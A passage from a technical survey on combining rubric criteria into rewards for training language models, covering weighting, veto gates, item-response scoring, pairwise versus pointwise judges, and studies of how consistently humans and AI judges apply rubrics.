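The easiest way to avoid choosing weights is to make them all equal. On the ibuprofen question, A fails only the item on alternatives and B fails only the one on the dose, so both score 3/4 and the reward favors neither. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes more generally how several minor criteria on formatting or tone can outweigh factual correctness, and how an answer gets double credit when two criteria describe the same property. It proposes estimating the importance of each criterion from the prompt and the rubric, without looking at any answers.

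Better weights break the tie, but B still gets 0.71 despite its wrong dose. In any sum, an answer can make up for a serious failure with easier points elsewhere, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls "compensation". *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes a way to measure it. A panel of experts decides which criteria are core, and the measure is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. B fails only on the dose, so if the panel considers the dose core, an answer can fail a core criterion and keep 71% of the score.

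Some developers therefore add a gate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, meets two or more of them only partly, gets stuck repeating itself, or mixes languages. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to answer questions about images, treats a confirmed pitfall as a veto. With a veto on false doses, B would get 0 and A would keep 8/10.

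A gate also has drawbacks. If all 16 answers to a hard prompt fail an essential criterion, they all score zero and GRPO can't learn from the differences between them. A single wrong verdict from the judge can also reduce a good answer's reward to zero, whereas in a sum it would remove only that criterion's weight.

Criteria can also depend on one another. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric had a further item, "explains why ibuprofen has this effect". A lenient judge might give a yes on this item to an answer that names the wrong risk and explains it fluently. A plain sum would then add the points, although the explanation is useless without the right risk. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) presents GEAR, which builds a graph of how a prompt's criteria depend on each other and uses it to adjust the judge's score for each criterion before calculating the reward.

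Then there are criteria that every answer meets. These add the same amount to every score, so under GRPO they have no effect and just use up the judge's time. A criterion that only some answers meet is more informative, but a sum takes no account of how hard it was to meet. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a solution from standardized testing. Each criterion gets a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The probability that an answer of quality q meets the criterion is then

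P(met) = Φ(a(q − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the most probable value of q, given all the verdicts and a bell-shaped starting assumption about quality. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the researchers keep updating it as the policy changes.

科技行者's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), a Chinese summary of the paper, gives an example with five criteria of increasing difficulty. Two answers each score 0.80 by weighted sum, but the IRT method estimates a quality of 1.00 for the answer that fails only the hardest criterion and 1.61 for the one that fails only the easiest. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with this method scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four sets of test prompts than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

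The gain is modest, and the method could favor unsafe answers. Nearly every answer avoids stating a dangerous dose, so the method would treat that criterion as easy. An answer that failed it but satisfied several that answers rarely meet might score higher than a safe one. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, which may not be true of a criterion about dangerous doses.

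### Ties, probabilities and saturated scores

Adding up yes-or-no verdicts often produces ties. In *Rubric-Arrow*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of answers this way where the better one was known. Both answers got the same score in 140 of 488 pairs from InfoBench and 115 of 444 from IFBench, two tests of instruction following.

To separate these answers, they used the judge's confidence. Before a language model writes "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to each word, and the probability of "true" minus that of "false" can serve as the criterion's score. A judge that gives "true" 90% and "false" 10% produces a score of 0.8, while one that is almost undecided produces a score near zero.

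| | InfoBench | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties resolved correctly, using the judge's probabilities | 98 of 140 | 68 of 115 |
| Ties resolved correctly, using random numbers | 63 of 140 | 67 of 115 |
| Correct decisions kept, using the judge's probabilities | 305 of 312 | 234 of 255 |
| Correct decisions kept, using random numbers | 160 of 312 | 130 of 255 |

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the judge's confidence is a meaningful way to break ties holds on InfoBench but not on IFBench, where confidence broke ties no better than random numbers did. Its only advantage there was that it left most of the correct decisions unchanged.

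*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria also contribute unequally to the reward when the gap between the judge's probabilities for meeting and missing a criterion differs from one criterion to another. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to answers that meet criterion X and 0.05 to those that don't. For criterion Y, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. The judge separates the answers correctly on both criteria, but with equal weights, meeting X adds 0.9 to the total and meeting Y adds only 0.2.

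A more accurate judge can make a worse reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the scores come from a "probe", a simple classifier applied to the internal activations of a language model as it processes a criterion. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model matched the reference verdicts better than one on a 1.7-billion-parameter model (0.864 against 0.835 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet the same policy reached a rubric score of 0.506 when trained with the larger probe and 0.643 when trained with the smaller one. The paper tentatively attributes this to saturation, because the larger probes gave more of the policy's answers scores close to the limit, which left GRPO fewer differences between answers to learn from.

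*From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested how much the choice of formula matters by keeping the criteria and verdicts the same and changing only how they were combined. It compared importance weights from 1 to 5 with the weighting scheme from Recursive Rubric Decomposition, and a flat list of criteria with a tree of grouped ones. No version was consistently better, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. This fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that removing the importance labels did no harm. But neither experiment tested a veto. Most sensible averages will give similar scores to an ordinary answer. They are least reliable for an answer like B, which does well on most criteria and badly on one that matters.

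### Scoring two answers side by side

In pairwise rubric comparison, the judge has both answers in front of it. *Open Rubric System*, from a team at Alibaba, describes a method called OpenRS that works as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and lists the differences in substance between them.
2. It turns these differences into weighted criteria for this particular pair. A fixed guideline, which the team calls a meta-rubric, tells it which kinds of criteria to put first and which failures it must never excuse.
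3. It compares the answers on each criterion and gives a verdict from −2 (clearly worse) to +2 (clearly better), with 0 for a draw.
4. A separate program takes the weighted average of the verdicts, so the judge never gives an overall score.
5. Where a program can check a requirement, such as a word limit, the answer gains a fixed amount for meeting it or loses the same amount for failing. Developers can also use such a check as a gate.

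The ibuprofen answers might get these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Pointwise verdicts (A, B) | Pairwise verdict for A | Weight × pairwise verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the risk | 5 | yes, yes | +1 | +5 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | yes, yes | 0 | 0 |
| Names an alternative painkiller | 2 | no, yes | −2 | −4 |
| Gives no false dose | 4 | yes, no | +2 | +8 |

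The products add up to 9 and the weights to 14, so A beats B by 9/14, or 0.64, on a scale from −2 to +2.

Both answers warn about the risk, so they get the same pointwise score on the first row. A judge that sees them together can prefer A's explanation, for example because B buries the same warning in a longer text. This slight preference accounts for 5 of A's 9 points. If the judge had slightly preferred B's explanation, the total would have been −1 and the answer with the wrong dose would have won. Pairwise comparison therefore still allows compensation, because it picks up differences of degree that a yes or a no would miss, and those differences can outweigh an error.

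OpenRS bases its criteria on differences between the two answers, so a real run might leave out the item about asking a pharmacist, where the answers are equal. The numerator would still be 9, but the divisor would fall to 11. The size of a win therefore depends partly on which criteria the judge lists.

The guideline is fixed while the judge works, but the Alibaba team improved it beforehand. They started from an expert-written version and had a model propose additions, deletions and changes. After each round, they kept the versions that brought the judge's verdicts closest to human choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The refined guideline raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench v2, a test of how well judges pick out the best answer, from 85.4% to 90.7%. For fields such as creative writing, people edit the guideline further after studying the judge's mistakes.

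### Comparing against one anchor

A judge can score 16 answers separately in 16 passes. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer it reads first. A group of G answers has G(G − 1)/2 pairs.

*Open Rubric System* uses a shortcut called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which comes from Writing-Zero, a 2025 project by some of the same researchers. The training program picks one answer from the group at random as an anchor, and the judge compares each of the others with it. Sixteen answers then need 15 comparisons instead of 120. An answer's reward is its weighted score against the anchor, adjusted up or down for the program-checked items. Training then continues much as it does with pointwise scores.

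The drawback of this saving is that most answers are never compared with each other. OpenRS writes new criteria for every pair, so two answers may be scored against the anchor under different criteria, yet the algorithm treats their scores as if they were on one scale. The rewards also depend on which answer is randomly drawn as the anchor. If the anchor is by far the worst answer in the group, the others may all beat it by similar margins, and the rewards will do little to show which of them is best.

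*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes pairwise comparisons between a coding model's attempts to fix a bug. Each round pairs attempts with similar records, as in a Swiss-style chess tournament. Eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of the 28 required to compare every pair, although six attempts still need all 15. The same model judges each pair using a rubric about visible debugging behavior, such as whether the attempt searched the right part of the code, and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. The researchers fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results and turn the scores into a small bonus or penalty.

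They also designed the reward so that tidy debugging cannot make up for failing the tests. The judge compares only attempts with the same test result, and in the main experiments the bonus applies only to failed attempts. These receive between −0.15 and +0.15, while an attempt that passes the tests receives 1. The bonus also gives GRPO a training signal when every attempt fails. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 34.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, against 32.1% with test results alone. In a shorter run, random bonuses of the same size gave no improvement (30.9% against 31.0%), while the comparisons raised the figure to 33.2%.

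### Which format makes the better reward?

*Open Rubric System* compares its pairwise method with a pointwise version that uses the same principles and the same judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The table also includes two partial versions. The results are for the Chinese subset of PPE Preference, which tests how well a judge predicts people's choices.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference |
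| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Both answers visible, but no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Full pairwise method | 90.7 | 82.3 |

The pairwise method did clearly better on both tests, but the advantage disappeared when the judge had to write its criteria before seeing either answer. So most of the gain seems to come from fitting the criteria to the pair, and little from judging the answers side by side. The Alibaba team acknowledges that a judge that has seen both answers may already prefer one, and then choose criteria that justify the preference.

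The pairwise version had a smaller lead on two other benchmarks, scoring 93.0 against 91.1 on RM-Bench and 91.6 against 90.9 on JudgeBench. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the pairwise method averaged 82.6 over the four benchmarks, while a scalar reward model built on the same Qwen model and trained on 26 million comparisons averaged 77.6. However, a scalar reward model of similar size built on Llama reached 84.3, so a judge with a rubric doesn't always beat a well-trained scalar model.

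A judge that does well on benchmarks may still be a poor guide for training, so the team also trained one policy model with each kind of reward:

| Test | Scalar reward model | Pointwise rubric | Pairwise rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
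| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The pairwise rubric has the best average, though it does slightly worse on EQ-Bench. Almost three quarters of its gain over the scalar reward model comes from JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well the trained model judges other people's writing. Without that test, the averages would be 74.6 for the scalar reward model, 74.4 for the pointwise rubric and 75.6 for the pairwise one. The pairwise rubric would still lead, but only narrowly, and these results come from a single policy model.

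The August 2026 paper *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that pointwise labels are richer than preferences, because a preference between two answers can be derived from their labels but not the reverse. A developer can also use the labels to calculate rewards, find a model's weak points and train cheaper judges.

This is a strong argument against bare preferences but a weaker one against comparing answers criterion by criterion, since the pairwise verdicts on the ibuprofen answers show where A won and lost. They don't show whether either answer met a given criterion. The 0 for advice could mean that both answers told the user to ask a pharmacist or that neither did. The pointwise labels record that both did, but not which answer explained the risk better. Pointwise labels are more useful when a yes or a no captures what matters, and pairwise verdicts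 are more useful when the answers all meet the criteria but differ in how well they do so.

The same paper tested its pointwise probe against Rubric-RM, a model trained to compare answers under a rubric. The probe ordered 92.4% of pairs correctly on one data set and 88.8% on another. Rubric-RM ordered at most 57.5% and 67.0% correctly, even excluding cases where a program couldn't read its verdict. But the test strongly favoured the probe, because the correct order was based on GPT-4o's pointwise scores and the probe was trained on GPT-4o's pointwise labels. A human annotator's scores agreed with GPT-4o's order on 48 of 50 pairs, but the annotator also scored one answer at a time, criterion by criterion, so this doesn't show which answer people would choose when they see both.

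### Training the rubric writer and the judge

OpenRS uses a general-purpose model as the judge and changes only its instructions. Two related projects, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW, also train the judge, together with a second model that writes the rubrics. Rubric-ARM compares answers in pairs, while Rubric-ARROW scores them one at a time. The two projects share some team members, start from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and learn from pairs of answers in which the preferred one is already known.

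*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which trains two models. One reads the prompt and writes a rubric. The other, the judge, reads the rubric and both answers, discusses each criterion and names a winner. The researchers first hold the rubric writer fixed and reward the judge for choosing the preferred answer and for covering every criterion. Then they hold the judge fixed and reward the writer for rubrics that lead the judge to the preferred answer. They repeat this cycle several times. Training the judge first worked better, averaging 74.8 over ten benchmarks, compared with 72.4 when the rubric writer went first. This is probably because a rubric writer can't learn much from a judge that misapplies its rubrics.

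When Rubric-ARM trains a policy, the anchor is the answer the policy gives when it always chooses the most probable next word. The judge compares every other answer with this anchor in both orders. Two wins earn a reward of 1, a split earns 0.5 and two losses earn 0. The verdicts on separate criteria are never turned into numbers, so this is the pairwise counterpart of asking for a single score with the rubric in view. The reward is also coarse, because if every answer beats the anchor in both orders, they all receive 1 and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO.

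Rubric-ARROW has to train a judge that sees one answer at a time on data that record only which of two answers won. Jiang and colleagues have the judge score both answers several times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is higher than the other answer's average, and a score for the other answer earns one if it is below the preferred answer's average. Averaging reduces the noise. If the judge's scores vary randomly around a true value with standard deviation σ, and the true values differ by Δ, then the chance of getting the order right with n scores per answer is

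Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

When the true difference is as large as the noise (Δ = σ), one score per answer gives the right order 76% of the time, and four scores per answer give it 81%. The researchers also penalize the rubric writer for long or repetitive rubrics. Removing this penalty lowered the average over the ten benchmarks from 73.1 to 72.3.

The two papers use the same ten benchmarks, so their averages can be set side by side:

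| Rubric writer and judge | Pairwise | Pointwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, untrained | 71.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained (Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW) | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| The same, with a vote among five runs | 76.2 | 75.6 |

The 29-point gap in the top row may overstate the advantage of comparison. Guessing would beat 42.1 on most of these tests, so ties probably counted as errors. With Qwen3-8B, the gap is under two points both before and after training. Training the models made a much bigger difference than the choice of format.

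Xu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues also used their judges to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Both papers report results on IFEval and AlpacaEval. With the two tests weighted equally, the policy trained by comparison averages 65.7 and the one trained on pointwise scores averages 65.4. On AlpacaEval alone, the policy trained by comparison has the higher raw win rate, 56.2% against 50.9%, but the lower win rate after correcting for answer length, 44.8% against 49.3%.

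## Which format gives the most consistent judgements?

People usually judge two things more consistently by comparing them than by rating each one separately. Written criteria can help, but in a direct test on legal work, rubric scores did much worse than plain comparisons. These findings look stronger or weaker depending partly on how researchers measure consistency.

### Agreement, self-agreement and order

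Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two annotators check ten answers to the ibuprofen question against the criterion "names the risk". Each says yes to nine answers and no to one, but they say no to different answers. They agree on eight out of ten, or 80%, which is slightly less than the 82% expected from two people who each said yes at random nine times out of ten (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

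Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. These two annotators have a kappa of −0.11. If each had said yes to five answers and no to five, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

Raters can also disagree with themselves. If a judge sees 20 answers twice and changes three verdicts, its self-agreement is 85%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their earlier reading only 53% of the time. When testing language models for consistency, researchers often reword the instruction too. *JudgeSense* (2026) proposes scoring a judge by the share of reworded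 instructions on which its decision stays the same. A score below 0.8 means that rewording alone changes more than one verdict in five.

Rank correlation compares a judge's ordering with the known correct one. Spearman's version runs from 1 for the correct order to −1 for a complete reversal, and random guesses average 0. With three answers, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The same swap leaves two of the three pairs right, so tau is 0.33.

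Agreement doesn't show that a judgement is correct. Two annotators who always prefer the longer answer agree perfectly, and both would pick the longer ibuprofen answer even though its dose is wrong. Language models may share such biases. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of students' short answers in which four models agreed with one another much more than with the human raters. Rank correlation tests correctness, but only if the "known" order is right.

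### Ratings against comparisons

The classical case for comparing goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on either. In the usual form of his model, each item has a true quality q, and a person comparing two items perceives the difference with some random error:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / σ)

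Here σ is the size of the error, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the true difference is as large as the error, people choose the better item 84% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way but uses a slightly different curve.

One objection is that ratings should contain everything a comparison does, as already argued for pointwise rubric scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether this holds for people in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers in each. They randomly assigned workers to versions of each task. Half the versions asked for a number, and half asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes.

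| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

The taglines and search results had no right answers, so for those two tasks the figures measure how often workers disagreed. Comparing did better than scoring in every case. If people compared things by first scoring each one in their heads, direct comparison would have had no advantage. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that raters may be strict or generous, and may drift from one to the other over time. A strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which answer is better.

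Ratings can still win, because each comparison yields only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues calculated how accurately each format recovers the true qualities of d items from n judgements. With ratings, the expected squared error per item is dσ_r²/n, where σ_r is the noise in a single rating. With comparisons, it is at most

(5/c²) × dσ_c²/n

where σ_c is the noise in a single comparison and c is a number no larger than 1/4, which gets smaller as the items' qualities spread out relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so a bigger budget doesn't change which format is better. The noise decides it. Since 5/c² is at least 80, the formula guarantees a win for comparisons only if the noise in ratings is about nine times as large. The bound is loose, though, and the real threshold is probably much lower.

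On spelling, where the two formats had similar error rates, ratings from five workers estimated the number of mistakes slightly better than comparisons did, with a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358. The paper gives this as its example of ratings winning, but the gap is tiny compared with the variation between runs. On city distances, comparisons cut the error from 0.330 to 0.168. Comparisons also ordered the items better on all three tasks where the researchers analysed order, including spelling (a tau of 0.277 against 0.129 for ratings). So the case for ratings is strongest when people need amounts and can estimate them almost as reliably as they can compare them.

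### When the two formats contradict each other

The choice of format may also change which answer wins. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise comparisons for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The judges were people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In almost 60% of pairs, the ratings implied a different result from the comparison.

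This figure is easy to misread, because it includes every pair in which one format gave a tie:

| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives a tie, the other picks a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats picked opposite winners much less often than the headline suggests. Ties were common because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6, and a seven-point scale leaves little room to separate answers of similar quality. Still, when both formats picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time for people and slightly more often for the model.

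Some of this disagreement would have happened without a change of format. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one annotator's comparisons matched the majority choice of three others, and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the human column above by the same rule gives 63.1%. Switching formats therefore seems to have caused about as much disagreement as switching annotators.

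The evaluation format affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the chosen answers by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate over a fixed rival by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people evaluated them by rating, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model 5.0.

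Later work suggests that rankings still depend on the format. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used data from InFoBench, in which the same three experts gave each answer an overall rating and filled in a yes-or-no checklist. The two resulting rankings had a tau of only 0.534, so the same people partly reordered the answers when the format changed. For language models, Baumartz and colleagues cite an experiment by Shibata and Miyamura in which models compared pairs of essays and a program turned the results into marks. This approach beat most methods that asked for a mark directly.

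### Do criteria make judges agree?

HealthBench provides one of the largest tests of how consistently experts apply a rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, nearly all judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so raw agreement was about 77.5%.

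The physicians' agreement looks better than the 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors, who ranked whole answers without a rubric. But the physicians said yes 77% of the time, which would produce about 65% agreement by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. Chance agreement on a choice between two answers is 50%, so the contractors' kappa is about 0.45, ignoring ties. The two groups judged different material, so this doesn't prove that comparisons are more consistent, but the physicians' higher percentage isn't evidence for rubrics.

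The identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. Physicians were similarly strict overall but disagreed about whether a particular answer met a particular criterion. Criteria that relied on value judgements produced slightly more disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from physicians being inconsistent in their own grading.

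Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%. If the ibuprofen user doesn't say which tablets they take, one physician might accept general advice while another expects a question about the tablets. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better prompts would remove only a modest part of it.

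AI judges can come close to this human level. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to getting yes and no verdicts right. Physicians judged against one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. Baumartz and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. However, they tried 523 prompt configurations, and choosing the best of so many probably overstates how well it would perform on new answers.

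None of these data sets shows how the same raters would have judged without criteria. Finding out would require an experiment in which people judge the same material with and without criteria.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, ran such an experiment with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at large American law firms and the rest came through Snorkel AI, a data company. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing and closing a deal. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

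To get answers of known quality, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write them at three levels. They asked it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, such as precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity, and generated 50 versions at each level for every task. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, alternating between the two methods from task to task.

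The researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons put the excellent level above the intermediate one in 29 of the 30 tasks. Rubric scores did so in 17, only slightly more than the 15 expected by chance.

The gap is much smaller for single judgements. One lawyer's comparison favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, and one lawyer's rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Pooling widens the gap. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and a majority of 17 independent votes is right about 93% of the time if each vote is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. When comparing, any two lawyers favoured the same level in just 55.3% of cases, though they usually saw different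 versions of the answers. Comparisons did better here because pooling cancelled out their errors, so a developer who collects one comparison per pair shouldn't expect anything close to 0.908.

The criterion-by-criterion scores from Yang and colleagues help explain why the rubrics did so badly. Answers from different levels received the same points about three quarters of the time, and when the points differed, the better answer had only a slight edge. Across all criterion comparisons, an excellent answer beat an intermediate one 14.1% of the time and lost 10.5% of the time. All the answers came from the same capable model working from the same documents, so they probably tended to include the same required items. In five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, most criteria concerned one of the six intended qualities, but mainly completeness. Checking for completeness can miss why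 a lawyer prefers one memo to another, since one may have sharper reasoning even if both mention every clause on the list.

The AI judge had a further problem with penalties. GPT-5.4 gave the better answers more positive points, but it also deducted more from them:

| Level of answer | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
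| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores ranked excellent work above intermediate work in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores barely helped. All eight AI judges tested also favoured the higher level more often in comparisons than in rubric scoring. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, favoured it in 89.0% of comparisons and 46.5% of rubric scorings.

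The biggest doubt about the result concerns length. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote the lower-level answers to make them longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged the new pairs. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate with length balanced would be halfway between, at 57.0%. That is close to the 54.2% rubrics achieved in the main experiment. Length can be a sign of substance in legal work, and the rewriting may have changed the quality of the answers. The follow-up also didn't include rubric scoring, so we can't tell how much of the rubric's disadvantage would remain if length were balanced.

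The intended order is also open to question. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience agreed with it in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years agreed in 74.3%. Perhaps the senior lawyers were less careful, or the "excellent" answers were often no better in ways that matter to them.

These findings conflict less with the successes of rubrics than they seem to. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that a rubric beats a plain rating when the judge sees one answer at a time, and Yang and colleagues didn't test plain ratings. RubricBench found that human criteria improve a judge's choice between two answers, but the worse answer is longer in many of its pairs, whereas the better answer was nearly always longer in the legal experiment. A judge that favours longer answers will therefore score poorly on RubricBench and well in the legal experiment.

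The legal experiment also changed two things at once, by removing the criteria and showing two answers together, so it doesn't show how consistent lawyers would be if they compared answers using the rubric. According to *SoK*, nobody has yet tested a format in which the grader compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and gives a reason for each criterion.

### How much does the wording matter?

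A rubric can also produce different verdicts depending on how it is presented to the judge. Huynh and colleagues varied how they presented several rubrics and measured how well two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, matched human ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau on InFoBench.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for one overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
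| The same, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Checklist, all questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Checklist, one question at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| The same, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Asking the checklist questions separately nearly tripled agreement with people. When the judges saw all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Examples raised agreement for overall ratings, though not by a statistically significant amount. They did little for the checklists, possibly because the checklist examples in this data set came from other tasks with different questions.

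The one-at-a-time checklist still did worse than a simple overall rating. The two rows use different human labels, so they are only roughly comparable. Huynh and colleagues suspect the checklist did worse partly because it gives every question equal weight.

Another test used school essays, with separate marks for qualities such as organisation and word choice. Adding context and three sample essays, and asking about each quality separately, improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on every quality. For word choice on one essay task, tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554, but for content on another it rose only from 0.696 to 0.698. Llama, when asked about each quality separately, sometimes agreed with people less if it was also given the context and sample essays. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works for one judge will work for its replacement.

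*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests how much a judge's scores change when a rubric is put in reverse order or paraphrased. The scores tended to shift more with methods that just give the judge the rubric's text than with the paper's own method, which first converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusts the scores. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics, which leave less room for interpretation.

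A good judge should keep its verdict when a criterion is paraphrased and change it when the criterion's meaning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests the second requirement by reversing criteria from HealthBench while leaving the conversation and the answer alone. For example, "States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" would become a requirement that the answer *not* state this. An answer can't meet both versions, so the verdict should flip every time. It flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been clumsy, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. Even so, the judge often seems to have reacted to the answer as a whole, with little regard for the criterion. Such a judge could score very well on stability under paraphrase.

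### Which tasks suit which format?

Rubrics give the most consistent judgements when each criterion is something specific that an answer either contains or doesn't. Baumartz and colleagues cite research on student answers in which models and people agreed more about facts and definitions than about points requiring inference. They also cite a study in medical education in which agreement fell as criteria moved from yes-or-no questions to finer scales. *SoK* reports that agreement also fell with finer labels in legal grading, and when a language model elaborated on rubrics that people had written.

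Splitting an overall judgement into parts seems to help most when that judgement is complicated. On one of Huynh and colleagues' essay tasks, which had an elaborate overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall marks had a tau of only 0.437 with people's marks. With examples and separate questions, its marks for individual qualities reached between 0.472 and 0.554. On another task with a simpler rubric, the overall marks already reached 0.695, which left little room for improvement, and the separate marks ranged from 0.639 to 0.698.

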